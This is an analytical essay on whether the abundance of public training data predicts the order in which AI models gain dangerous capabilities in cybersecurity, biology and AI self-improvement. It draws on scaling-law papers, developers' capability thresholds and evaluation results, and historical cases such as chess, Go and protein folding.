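# Does data abundance predict which dangerous capabilities AI acquires first?

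## What does the question mean, and what would count as an answer?

The data-abundance hypothesis is that AI reaches expert-level performance earlier in fields with more public data. The idea is appealing because the leading AI systems are large language models, programs that initially learn from enormous quantities of existing text and code. If it is correct, someone who wanted to predict the next dangerous ability (such as hacking, help with biological weapons, or the automation of AI research) could start by counting what people have published in each field.

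Recent history makes the counting look less promising, because which capability came first depends on the measure. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, models first matched specialists on open-ended written questions in biology and chemistry in 2024, and later beat that mark by up to 60%. In 2025 the institute tested its first model that could complete expert-level hacking tasks, which usually require over ten years of experience. On that evidence, biology came first. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the developer had placed a model, GPT-6 Astra, at the higher of its two danger levels for the first time, and the field was cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and risks, places it one level lower in biology and below both levels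 in AI self-improvement.

Part of this puzzle arises because the capabilities are measured differently. Answering a question about a virus is very different from growing one, and the AI Security Institute cautions that knowledge alone falls far short of the laboratory support a PhD researcher can give. The specialist baseline was also fairly low, with people who had PhDs or equivalent professional experience scoring 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. But the different measures don't explain why hacking went so quickly from trailing to leading. Going further requires knowing what a model learns from and which data the hypothesis refers to.

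### How a model learns

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of existing data. A language model learns to predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). Given "water boils at 100 degrees", for example, it assigns a probability to each possible next word. If the text continues with "Celsius" and the model gave that word a probability of *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is small when *p* is near 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average penalty over the whole body of text. The penalty measures only how well the model predicts the text, not whether a sentence is true or a program works.

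In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model makes attempts, each attempt receives a score, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored higher. If a model writes fifty repairs for a program with a bug, training makes the behaviour behind the successful repairs more likely, even if no human ever wrote those repairs down. OpenAI trains its reasoning models this way so that they learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes before answering.

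A verifier is a program, test or procedure that supplies the score. For the buggy program, it might be the project's own test suite, which runs in seconds. For a mutation's effect on a protein, the most direct verifier is a laboratory experiment, which takes longer and costs money each time.

Synthetic data are training material generated by a model or program rather than recorded from people or nature. For example, a short script can print a million long-division problems with correct answers. Transfer is improvement in one field caused by training in another. It would occur, for example, if practice at finding faults in Python programs made a model better at finding faults in laboratory procedures.

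Reinforcement learning can make up for missing human examples, but it needs some successful attempts to reinforce. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then *n* independent attempts include at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries has a 63% chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts. If it succeeds once in a million tries, that chance falls to about 0.1%. A verifier that gives partial credit eases the problem. Still, this is a reason to expect pretraining data to matter even in fields where checking is easy, because they raise the model's initial success rate enough for reinforcement learning to work.

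### Four kinds of data

Whether biology has a lot of data depends on which of at least four meanings of "data" one uses.

One kind of data is finished human products, such as papers, textbooks and source code, which people publish once the work is over. A second is measurements of nature, such as protein sequences, which record what exists but not necessarily what it does. A third is labelled outcomes, which pair a thing or a change with its result, such as a mutation with the resulting loss of activity. A fourth is records of how work was done, including notebooks, abandoned attempts and the order in which an engineer tried things. People seldom keep these records in full, and they publish even less of them. Some of what full records would contain is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down.

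Biology has plenty of the first two: a vast published literature and well over a hundred million protein sequences in public databases. Labelled outcomes are scarcer. To test whether Astra could predict the effects of mutations, OpenAI used unpublished measurements of 411 single-amino-acid changes to a human protein called SHP2. SHP2 is nearly 600 amino acids long, and each position could hold any of 19 alternatives, so more than 11,000 such changes are possible. The measurements cover under 4% of them, for one well-studied protein. Astra received about half of the results and had to predict the rest. It scored 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. OpenAI's provisional threshold for worrying ability was 0.60.

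Astra also fell short on a test that supplied more labels. In this test, built by the company Dyno Therapeutics, the model received 5,000 labelled sequences for the shell of AAV, a small virus that gene therapists use to deliver DNA, and had to rank 1,100 more by how well the virus would package. Its rank correlation with the real results was 0.528, below the provisional threshold of 0.600. A simple baseline built on ESM-2, a biological AI model trained on protein sequences, scored 0.288, so Astra was clearly picking up some of the pattern. But its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 0.529. Astra is much better than Sol at hacking but did not improve on this test, though its SHP2 score did rise, from 0.30 to 0.40. Scarce labels could plausibly explain the weak results, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell whether the problem is a shortage of data or the difficulty of the task.

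Records of work are scarcer still, to the point that OpenAI had to have some written. It asked scientists with PhDs to transcribe 52 procedures that they had personally used in the laboratory, and to alter several steps of any procedure that came from a publication. The scientists then invented realistic mistakes, three per procedure, for a model to diagnose. Astra got 48% of these right, well above the 36.4% that marked the 80th percentile of twelve experts. On a companion test about commonly published procedures it got 41%, *below* the experts' 54%. (OpenAI's models refuse some biology questions. Counting every refusal as a correct answer gives 63% and 45%, and the comparison with the experts comes out the same way.)

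A count of published procedures would suggest the opposite. The comparison is limited, because the questions and experts differed, and the unpublished procedures presumably drew on plenty of published biology. But it does show that gaps in the written record don't always lead to lower test scores. It doesn't show whether a model that can diagnose a failed experiment from a written account could guide a beginner through a real one.

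### What High and Critical mean

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has decided in advance to require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and needs strong safeguards before release. A model at Critical presents a meaningful risk of a kind of threat with no ready precedent, and needs strong safeguards during development as well. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

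The definitions for each field, in paraphrase, are these. A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat; or, with laboratory equipment attached, carries out the whole making of a biological threat with no human involved |
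| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Working alone, finds zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and builds working attacks on them; or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving each OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research: either a superhuman research agent, or a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |

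OpenAI set these thresholds according to harm, and they aren't all equally far from where models started. The High threshold in biology concerns what a novice can do with a model's help, the Critical threshold in cybersecurity concerns what a model can do without human guidance, and the High threshold in self-improvement concerns the productivity of one company's staff. A model could cross the thresholds in a different order from the one in which its underlying skills grew, which limits how much we can learn about the role of data from the order of crossings.

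The evidence behind a rating varies too. Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity rests partly on expert-led tests in which OpenAI found that the model discovered unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Its High rating in biology is more of a precaution. Astra passed three of four indicative tests, but two of those may have become too easy to be informative, and OpenAI allows that further laboratory studies could change the conclusion. Ratings also change quickly. Three weeks before the Critical decision, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) only that it could not rule out that level. By late November, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), was quoting the company's judgment that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached High in self-improvement. The definitions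 may change as well, since OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the framework.

### Three versions of the hypothesis

People who say AI "follows the data" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for another.

The *weak version* is that a model is more accurate about material that occurred more often in its training data. This could be true whatever the order in which models acquire capabilities in different fields. One test is to count how often facts appear in a pretraining set and check whether accuracy rises with the count. But common facts may also be easier, so a better test is data filtering, which means training a model without chosen material and comparing it with one trained on the full data. If the filtered model did just as well on that material, that would be evidence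 against the weak version, at least for that sort of knowledge.

Even where the weak version holds, it may cover little beyond recall. OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. The company worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it assembled 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI found that Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new set, and that it also discovered and used two zero-days. Recall can't explain those two, because nobody had reported them, but the skill that found them may still depend heavily on the code in pretraining.

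The *strong version* is that the volume of data determines the order in which fields reach expert level, where expert level means matching a stated group of specialists on a stated test. A fair trial would rank fields by data volume beforehand, then compare that ranking with the order in which they reached expert level on tests of similar difficulty. Close agreement across many fields would support the claim. A data-poor field reaching expert level well before a data-rich one would count heavily against it, and a system reaching expert level with no human examples would be even stronger evidence against it.

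Biology and hacking do not yet count as such a reversal. A defender of the strong version can reply that AI became good at written biology questions early because papers are plentiful, and at biological design late because labelled outcomes are few. That may be right, but someone who can choose the kind of data after seeing the result can explain any order. The strong version can be tested only if its defender names the kind of data, and the unit for counting it, in advance.

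On the *conditional version*, data matter until something else can supply the same training signal, the information that determines which behaviour training makes more likely. Human examples can supply this signal, but so can a verifier, so this version is close to the AI researcher Jason Wei's rule that AI will master tasks in proportion to how easy they are to check. If the conditional version is right, the amount of human data should predict progress fairly well in fields without a verifier that is easy to use, and poorly in fields that have one, once pretraining has made models capable enough to learn from it. Evidence against this version would be a field that had an excellent verifier and heavy reinforcement learning but stayed stuck for lack of human examples, or a field with neither data nor a verifier that reached expert level at about the same time as the others. The second case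 would suggest transfer, or a general ability that rises in all fields at once.

The dangerous fields alone can't settle the question. OpenAI tracks three, and AI could acquire those three capabilities in only six orders, so a random guess would be right one time in six. The three also aren't a random sample, because OpenAI tracks a field only if, among other conditions, tests can measure the ability. A fair test of the strong version needs more fields, most of them harmless, such as translation, chess and image recognition.

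## Why would more data bring a capability sooner?

Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas linking a model's error to its size, data and computation, give the most precise reason to expect more data to help. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues derived the best-known one by training over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022). Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after a model the team built to test it.

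### The Chinchilla law

The formula is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

*L* is the average pretraining penalty per token (a word or a fragment of one). *N* is the number of parameters, the model's internal numbers, and *D* is the number of tokens the model trains on. *E* is the lowest value *L* can reach, since even a perfect predictor couldn't always predict which of several reasonable words a writer chose. The term with *N* is the extra penalty due to the model's limited size, and the term with *D* is the extra penalty due to limited training data. The exponents α and β determine how fast those two terms shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

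Hoffmann and colleagues reported *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. To halve the data term, *D* must grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.28), or about 12. Halving it again takes another factor of 12, so cutting it to a quarter requires about 140 times the original data.

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. A model with that loss gives the correct token a probability of about 14% (as a geometric average). With twelve times as much text, that probability would be about 16%.

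These constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They had noticed that the original margins of error were so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The Chinchilla team confirmed that the cause was their fitting program stopping too early. Rounding the data exponent to 0.28 made the published formula fit even worse.

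| | Original fit (2022) | Corrected fit (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Size term for Chinchilla | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Data term for Chinchilla | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Data exponent | 0.28 | 0.366 |
| Extra data needed to halve the data term | 12 times | 6.7 times |

So data go further than the original constants implied, but there is also less error left for them to remove. Returns still diminish steeply.

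The paper's practical advice held up. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing model size and data in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Developers had been following a 2020 scaling law under which ten times more computation called for a model 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times more data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces that imbalance to a bias introduced by extrapolating from the early part of training runs. Chinchilla used the same computation as an earlier model, Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data, and beat it by more than seven points on a broad multiple-choice exam. Many developers now go far past 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

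That is good evidence that more text makes a better language model, but much weaker evidence about the order in which fields reach expert level, because *D* counts all the training text, not just the text about one field. The constants also don't carry over neatly to other data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) points out that, for the computation used to train Gopher, one of the Chinchilla team's estimates of the ideal model size was 40 billion parameters, while another, based on a different method and a different collection of text, was 73 billion.

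### Smooth error and sudden skill

Average error can also reveal almost nothing about a particular skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 comes from virology. If a model's penalty on those tokens falls from 2 to 1, an enormous improvement, the overall average falls by only 0.0001.

Conversely, a skill can appear suddenly while the error falls smoothly. Educating Silicon's *On the ordering of miracles*, an essay from December 2023, gives the example of a model that learns to predict letters while its users count how many words pass a spell-check. If the model gets each letter right 80% of the time, independently, it spells a ten-letter word correctly 11% of the time. This rises to 35% at 90% accuracy per letter, and to 90% at 99%. The model's letter accuracy improves steadily, but someone who looks only at long words sees little success at first and then a rapid increase.

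Many dangerous tasks, like the long word, have several steps that must all succeed. So even with a scaling law fitted to the right field, it is hard to predict when a capability will arrive. A forecaster would also need to know how error on each step affects success at the whole task.

### Rare facts and rare concepts

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) compared models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer. For the question of which city Dante was born in, these were documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000.

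The counts were rough. Of the 300 matched documents the team inspected, only a third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some relevant information. But the difficulty of the questions doesn't seem to explain the pattern. People who had the background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, and a smaller model became less accurate when the team retrained it without the relevant documents. I think this is fairly strong support for the weak version of the hypothesis, at least for recall.

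Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, found a similar pattern in images. They tested 34 models that match pictures to captions or generate pictures from text. For each of 4,029 concepts, they counted the examples in five training sets where the concept appeared in both the caption and the picture. Each tenfold increase in examples improved performance by about the same amount, so going from 100 examples to 1,000 helped about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The pattern persisted after the team removed the 50 million training images most similar to the tests. On a new test of 290 rare concepts, such as the wormsnake, accuracy was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, a standard test, although the gap was smaller for more capable models.

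Counting examples of the exact task can be misleading, because models recombine what they have learned. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, selected pictures containing combinations of objects that never occurred together in training. The models found these pictures from captions about as well as they found pictures of familiar combinations. Their performance was predictable from how often each object had appeared separately. The team combined the counts with a geometric mean, so an object seen a million times and another seen a hundred times count like two objects seen 10,000 times each. The absence of published examples of a dangerous capability is therefore limited comfort if the ingredients are common. The study covers only objects in pictures, though, and combining the steps of an attack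 or an experiment is presumably harder.

Model size can make up for a lot of scarcity. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references existed. Among the 16 models best suited to comparison, size explained 42% of the variation in quality, and the number of publications on the topic explained another 18%. In their fitted formula, quality follows an S-shaped curve in

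1.48 × log₁₀(size) + 0.46 × log₁₀(publications) − 5.19

with size in billions of parameters. Making a model ten times larger adds 1.48, which is as much as making the topic about 1,600 times more common. (Larger models may also have had better training data, so some of this credit probably belongs to the data.) Scarcity didn't stop mattering. The largest model with a known size, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change, with about 1.2 million publications, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. Smith and colleagues had no access to the training sets and describe their study as correlational.

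### Do reasoning models weaken the link?

Reasoning models depend less on frequency than earlier models did, but they still depend on it.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. One task was to decode messages in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The rule determines the answer completely, so it shouldn't matter whether the answer is a likely sentence. But the older GPT-4 had an accuracy of 51% for likely sentences and 13% for unlikely strings of words, according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025). o1 did much better throughout, with accuracies ranging from 92% to 47%, but the gap in percentage points was no smaller.

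The frequency of the *task* mattered less. Making acronyms from the second letter of each word is much rarer than using the first letter, yet o1 scored 99.9% on the rare version and 100% on the common one. However, it needed far more computation for the rare version, and a gap in scores reappeared on harder tasks, such as sorting words into reverse alphabetical order when they all began with the same letter.

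In more recent models, the remaining dependence on data seems to lie in retrieving facts rather than storing them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) counted a fact as stored if a model could complete the original Wikipedia passage, and as known if the model could also answer differently worded questions about the fact, in both directions. The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the 2,150 facts tested. That is a striking change from Kandpal and colleagues' estimate that good accuracy on rare facts might take a quadrillion parameters, though every fact tested came from Wikipedia, which training sets cover unusually well.

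Without reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Pro could retrieve about 85% of the facts it had stored from popular pages, but only 63% of those from obscure pages. Reasoning helped more with the obscure facts, which cut the gap from 21.4 points to 12.5. Across reasoning models, it recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they had failed to retrieve directly, but at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. So reasoning can partly compensate for a fact being rare, but it usually can't supply a fact the model hasn't stored.

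A programming test seems to show a much stronger dependence on data. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five models the same 80 problems in different programming languages. The best models solved all 80 in Python. In five obscure languages, which have 340 to over 60,000 times fewer public code repositories than Python, the best scores ranged from 0% to 11%, even though the models had the documentation.

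I don't think this tells us much about data, because people designed these languages to be awkward. One has only eight commands, and another consists entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. If scarcity were driving the results, the scarcer languages should also have been the harder ones among the five, and they weren't:

| Language | Public repositories | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
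| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.1. With five languages and scores this low (2.5% is two problems), that isn't strong evidence against an effect of data either. Stronger models have also been released since the study, which tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, among others. A better test would use a new language that is as easy as Python but has almost no published code.

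### How many errors can the use bear?

Educating Silicon proposes that when a capability arrives depends on how much training data a developer can get and how often the system can fail and still be useful. Even a perfect measure of a field's data would leave out the second factor, which determines how good the model needs to be.

The essay's main comparison is between generating images and driving. The internet supplies huge numbers of captioned pictures cheaply, and someone who wants an illustration can discard half the attempts. Companies that build driverless cars had to collect their own data. Human drivers have a collision only once every 20,000 to 500,000 miles, depending on the kind of driving. If each tenth of a mile counts as one output, a car that matches them can fail only once in 200,000 to 5 million outputs. That standard is 100,000 to 2.5 million times stricter than allowing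 one failure in two.

If failures are treated as the data term in the Chinchilla law, cutting them by a factor of 100,000 to a million would take 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ times as much data with the original exponent, and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ times with the corrected one. The essay uses the original exponent but gives about 10¹⁵, which doesn't follow from it. The essay also warns that the law doesn't really apply to driving, which matters more than the arithmetic. By the time of the essay, the company Cruise was already reporting 4 million driverless miles, though nobody had collected anything like 10¹⁵ times the data behind an image generator.

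A crash isn't equivalent to a wrongly predicted token. A car can slow down when its software is unsure, and much of driving is repetitive. The size of the gap also depends on the arbitrary choice to count each tenth of a mile as one output. Counting each whole mile instead would make the requirement ten times looser. So I'd use the account to predict that art comes before driving, but not how long the wait will be. The essay predicted that new methods would shorten the wait, in particular more deliberation before each output, which is roughly what reasoning models now do.

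Tolerance for error also depends on how easily someone can check the result. The essay cites a protein-design system whose designs worked 10–20% of the time. That is good enough because a laboratory can test the candidates and keep any that work. At a 10% success rate, ten candidates give a 65% chance of at least one success. A passenger, by contrast, can't try ten journeys and keep the best one.

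The essay mentions a third factor, how varied the task is, and suggests that a robot might learn one routine operation from relatively few examples. Adding this factor is sensible, but it makes the account harder to test. The author used rough estimates to place applications on a chart of data against error, and with three factors to adjust, one can make almost any historical order fit. The estimates, like the choice of data type, need to be made before the result is known.

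### "Cognitive dark matter"

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that AI ability is uneven because some human thinking leaves little trace in what people write or do. A finished essay doesn't show when its author noticed that an argument was failing, or why they dropped it. The paper's list of poorly recorded abilities includes monitoring one's own thinking, switching strategy, learning throughout life, coming up with new explanations, and understanding other people. This extends the earlier point about missing work records, because even a complete notebook would leave out such thoughts.

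In one example, Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models, ten times each, to write a small chess application with three positions in which the player could win in one move. The models wrote competent code for the board but often included illegal positions. In separate sessions, the coding tool Claude Code kept making the same mistake after feedback, although it had already loaded a chess library that could have checked the positions. Mineault and colleagues reasonably interpret this as a failure of self-monitoring, but the example can't show that missing data caused the failure.

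Most of the paper's evidence is correlational. The paper surveys 21 large collections of brain recordings and finds that most concern vision and language, which AI handles well. But language models didn't learn language from brain recordings, so a shortage of recordings can't explain what the models lack. A direct test would compare how much training data exists for each ability with how well models perform it.

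They also took 37 benchmarks (standard tests) that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had used to launch models, and had GPT-5.2 sort them by the abilities they tested. Very few tested abilities in the top tier, which contains most of the "dark" abilities. This finding is partly circular, because the classification they borrowed defines that tier as abilities that AI research has *rarely explored*, which the usual benchmarks would be unlikely to cover well.

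Weak benchmarks could produce the same uneven pattern even if human data were plentiful. Developers train for what they measure, so an ability that nobody tests may lag. Mineault and colleagues partly accept this, since they argue that progress stalls where both data and evaluation are limited. But if the problem is evaluation, a good test should bring rapid progress without new records of human thought.

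ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles with unfamiliar rules, provides something close to a test of this. Mineault and colleagues name it as one of two exceptions among the 37 benchmarks, because it requires switching strategy. When François Chollet and colleagues introduced it in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to the test's organisers, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz. Developers may have bought or generated relevant training material, and solving puzzles is only part of mental flexibility. But the scores rose without the large programme of brain and behaviour recording that Mineault and colleagues propose, so I think measurement explains a good part of the pattern.

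The most interesting evidence from Mineault and colleagues concerns how success falls as tasks get longer. If a model had the same chance of going wrong at every moment, the tasks it completed 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those it completed half the time. For models since GPT-4 the ratio is about a fifth, and for people it is about a twenty-fifth, so human success falls much more slowly as tasks get longer. Mineault and colleagues attribute the difference to people noticing and repairing their mistakes. It could also arise because the human figures pool people of different skill. If some nearly always succeed and others fail early, the group's success will fall slowly even if nobody repairs anything.

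Progress has been rapid despite the difference, whatever its cause. GPT-4 could complete half of the tasks that take people 4 minutes, and Anthropic's Mythos can complete half of those that take 16 hours, yet the ratio stayed roughly the same. Mineault and colleagues propose recording about 500 hours of people doing tasks that use the neglected abilities, then training models on the recordings. An informative test would compare a model trained this way with one given the same amount of extra training on ordinary data, using tests that neither had trained for.

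## Did data-rich fields reach expert level first in the past?

The best-known historical argument for the importance of data is *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a short 2016 essay by the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross on Edge, an online forum for scientists and writers. Wissner-Gross worked out how old the main algorithm and the main dataset were when each of six famous AI successes occurred.

| Success | Year | Algorithm and its age | Dataset and its age |
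|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 1994 | Hidden Markov model, 10 years | Spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts, 3 years |
| IBM's Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess | 1997 | NegaScout search, 14 years | 700,000 grandmaster games, 6 years |
| Google translates Arabic and Chinese | 2005 | Statistical translation, 17 years | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text, under a year |
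| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | Mixture of experts, 20 years | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and similar sites, 1 year |
| Google's GoogLeNet classifies objects in pictures | 2014 | Convolutional network, 25 years | ImageNet, about 1.5 million labelled pictures, 4 years |
| DeepMind's program plays 29 Atari games | 2015 | Q-learning, 23 years | Arcade Learning Environment, over 50 games, 2 years |
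| Average | | 18.2 years | 2.7 years |

Wissner-Gross suggested that datasets, rather than algorithms, may have been holding AI back. He reasoned that a breakthrough needs several ingredients and comes soon after the last one arrives, so the newest ingredient was probably the bottleneck. This is sensible, but it concerns when a dataset appeared, while the strong version of the hypothesis concerns how much data each field has. Grandmaster games, web pages and labelled pictures have no common unit, so the six fields in the table can't be ranked by how much data they have.

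### What do the short gaps mean?

The essay dates algorithms and datasets by different rules. In five of the six cases, it dates the algorithm from its first publication, although the successful system used a later "variant". It dates Watson's documents from their latest update, although Wikipedia opened in 2001. If Watson's text is dated from the start of Wikipedia, the average dataset age rises to 4.2 years. If GoogLeNet's algorithm is dated from GoogLeNet's own 2014 design, the average algorithm age falls to 14 years.

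Small refinements also add up, so an algorithm that people have improved every year for two decades isn't really 20 years old. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that better algorithms had brought gains 50–100% as large as those from better hardware, mostly through incremental improvements.

The table also has no column for hardware. Computers got faster every year, so the hardware behind each success was always fairly new, and by the essay's reasoning it would be a bottleneck every time. Hardware probably was the bottleneck for Deep Blue, which had 480 purpose-built chess chips and examined around 200 million positions a second, while the grandmaster games mainly guided its openings. Souza, Geuna and Rodriguez (2024) similarly argue that open labelled datasets became so important for neural networks because computing power had stopped being the main obstacle.

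For image recognition, the research group Epoch AI studied a hundred computer vision models and attributed roughly 45% of the progress on ImageNet to more computation, 45% to better algorithms and only 10% to more data. (It used Shapley values, which average what each ingredient adds over every order in which they could be added.) The estimate covers only progress made after ImageNet existed, so it doesn't measure how much creating ImageNet mattered. Epoch AI also points out that the relative importance of each ingredient depends on the performance target. An old algorithm can reach an easy target with more computation, which makes algorithms look unimportant, but it might never reach a hard one, which makes algorithms look like nearly everything.

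A bigger problem is that all six cases are successes. Suppose researchers release 1,000 datasets and ten of them lead to a breakthrough within three years. Someone who studied only those ten breakthroughs would find a recent dataset behind every one, even though 99% of the releases led to no breakthrough in that time.

In speech recognition, how old the dataset was at the time of success depends on which achievement counts as success. The newspaper recordings were mostly of people reading aloud, and probably no system in 1994 could transcribe ordinary conversation as well as a person. Microsoft researchers reported matching professional transcribers on recorded telephone calls in 2016. The standard collection of such calls, Switchboard, dates from the early 1990s, so by that milestone the dataset was about 25 years old rather than three.

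In translation, Google had 1.8 trillion tokens of text in 2005, more than the 1.4 trillion that Chinchilla trained on in 2022. That was enough text, by volume, for a modern language model, but Google lacked the computation to use it that way, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, wasn't invented until 2017. The essay calls the 2005 result a breakthrough, not human-level. Microsoft claimed parity with professional translators on Chinese–English news in 2018. A defender of the hypothesis could fairly reply that a translation program needs matching pairs of sentences, which are much scarcer than plain text.

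Even a new dataset may be a sign that a breakthrough is near rather than its cause, because people are more willing to pay for a large dataset when a problem looks almost solved. Google gathered its text in the same year as the translation result, presumably because it already had a system that could use it.

The Atari "dataset" is a simulator that contains the games but no records of anyone playing them. DeepMind's program generated its own experience, about 38 days of play per game, and learned from the score. The score served as a verifier, so this case fits the conditional version of the hypothesis better than the strong one.

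The essay also makes a prediction, which is a fairer test than a look back. Wissner-Gross thought that, given the right datasets, the algorithms and hardware of the time might be enough for machines to write long compositions at a human level, complete standardised exams or even pass the Turing test within a few years. Language models can now do these things and learned them largely from text, so Wissner-Gross was right that data was important. But they also needed the transformer and far more computation than anyone was using in 2016, so the prediction was too optimistic about existing algorithms and hardware.

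### Chess and Go

Go is a good comparison for chess because both are board games with large collections of expert play. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016, 19 years after Deep Blue's victory. AlphaGo had first learned to predict moves from about 160,000 games by strong amateurs. Deep Blue's collection of games was over four times as large, but that can hardly explain the 19-year delay.

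Differences between the games better explain why computers mastered chess before Go. A typical Go position offers about 250 legal moves, and a typical chess position about 35. Looking four moves ahead therefore means checking about 3.9 billion sequences in Go and 1.5 million in chess. A chess program can also estimate roughly who is winning by counting the pieces, which doesn't work in Go. AlphaGo used neural networks to make that estimate. In 2017 its successor, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed it without using records of human games, so such records weren't necessary.

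### Proteins and RNA

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists spent decades trying to predict the shape from the sequence. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, has collected shapes measured in the laboratory since 1971. Since 1994 researchers have held a contest every two years, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), to predict shapes that laboratories haven't yet published. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 led the 2020 round, in which the best predictions were about as accurate as experiments for roughly two-thirds of single proteins.

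The archive was then 49 years old. Adding this one case to Wissner-Gross's table would raise the average dataset age from 2.7 years to 9.3. The comparison is a little unfair because the archive started nearly empty. According to *GrAfSS*, a paper about a tool for comparing structures, the archive registered 16,401 entries in its first thirty years and held 185,533 in its fiftieth, so over 90% of the entries arrived after 2001.

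But researchers needed more than additional structures. Hong, Zhan and Zhou (2025), in *On the Completeness of Existing RNA Fragment Structures*, point out that for many years before AlphaFold 2, the archive had contained nearly all the shapes that short pieces of protein take. The leading programs before 2018 assembled their predictions from such pieces. AlphaFold 2 made much better use of the archive, with help from public databases of protein sequences. When two positions in a protein touch, a mutation at one often goes with a compensating mutation at the other, so comparing related sequences from many species gives clues about which positions touch.

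Around 200,000 structures is a small dataset by the standards of modern AI. Educating Silicon remarks that protein folding works much better than almost anyone expected, given relatively modest training data. It also reached this level four years before language models, which had trillions of tokens to learn from, matched specialists on written biology questions. A structure holds far more information than a token, but text would probably still come out ahead of proteins in any reasonable unit of data.

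According to Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, the early contests tested whether predictions were useful at all, while recent ones mostly test how close they are to replacing experiments. Scarce data still seem to explain some of the failures. CASP (2026), the organisers' description of the latest round, lists proteins with little evolutionary information, such as those from viruses and parasites, among the remaining weaknesses. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a Chinese team took first place in several categories at that round with a system that adds evolutionary information and selects among the outputs of several prediction programs. However, a first place doesn't show how close the predictions came to experimental results.

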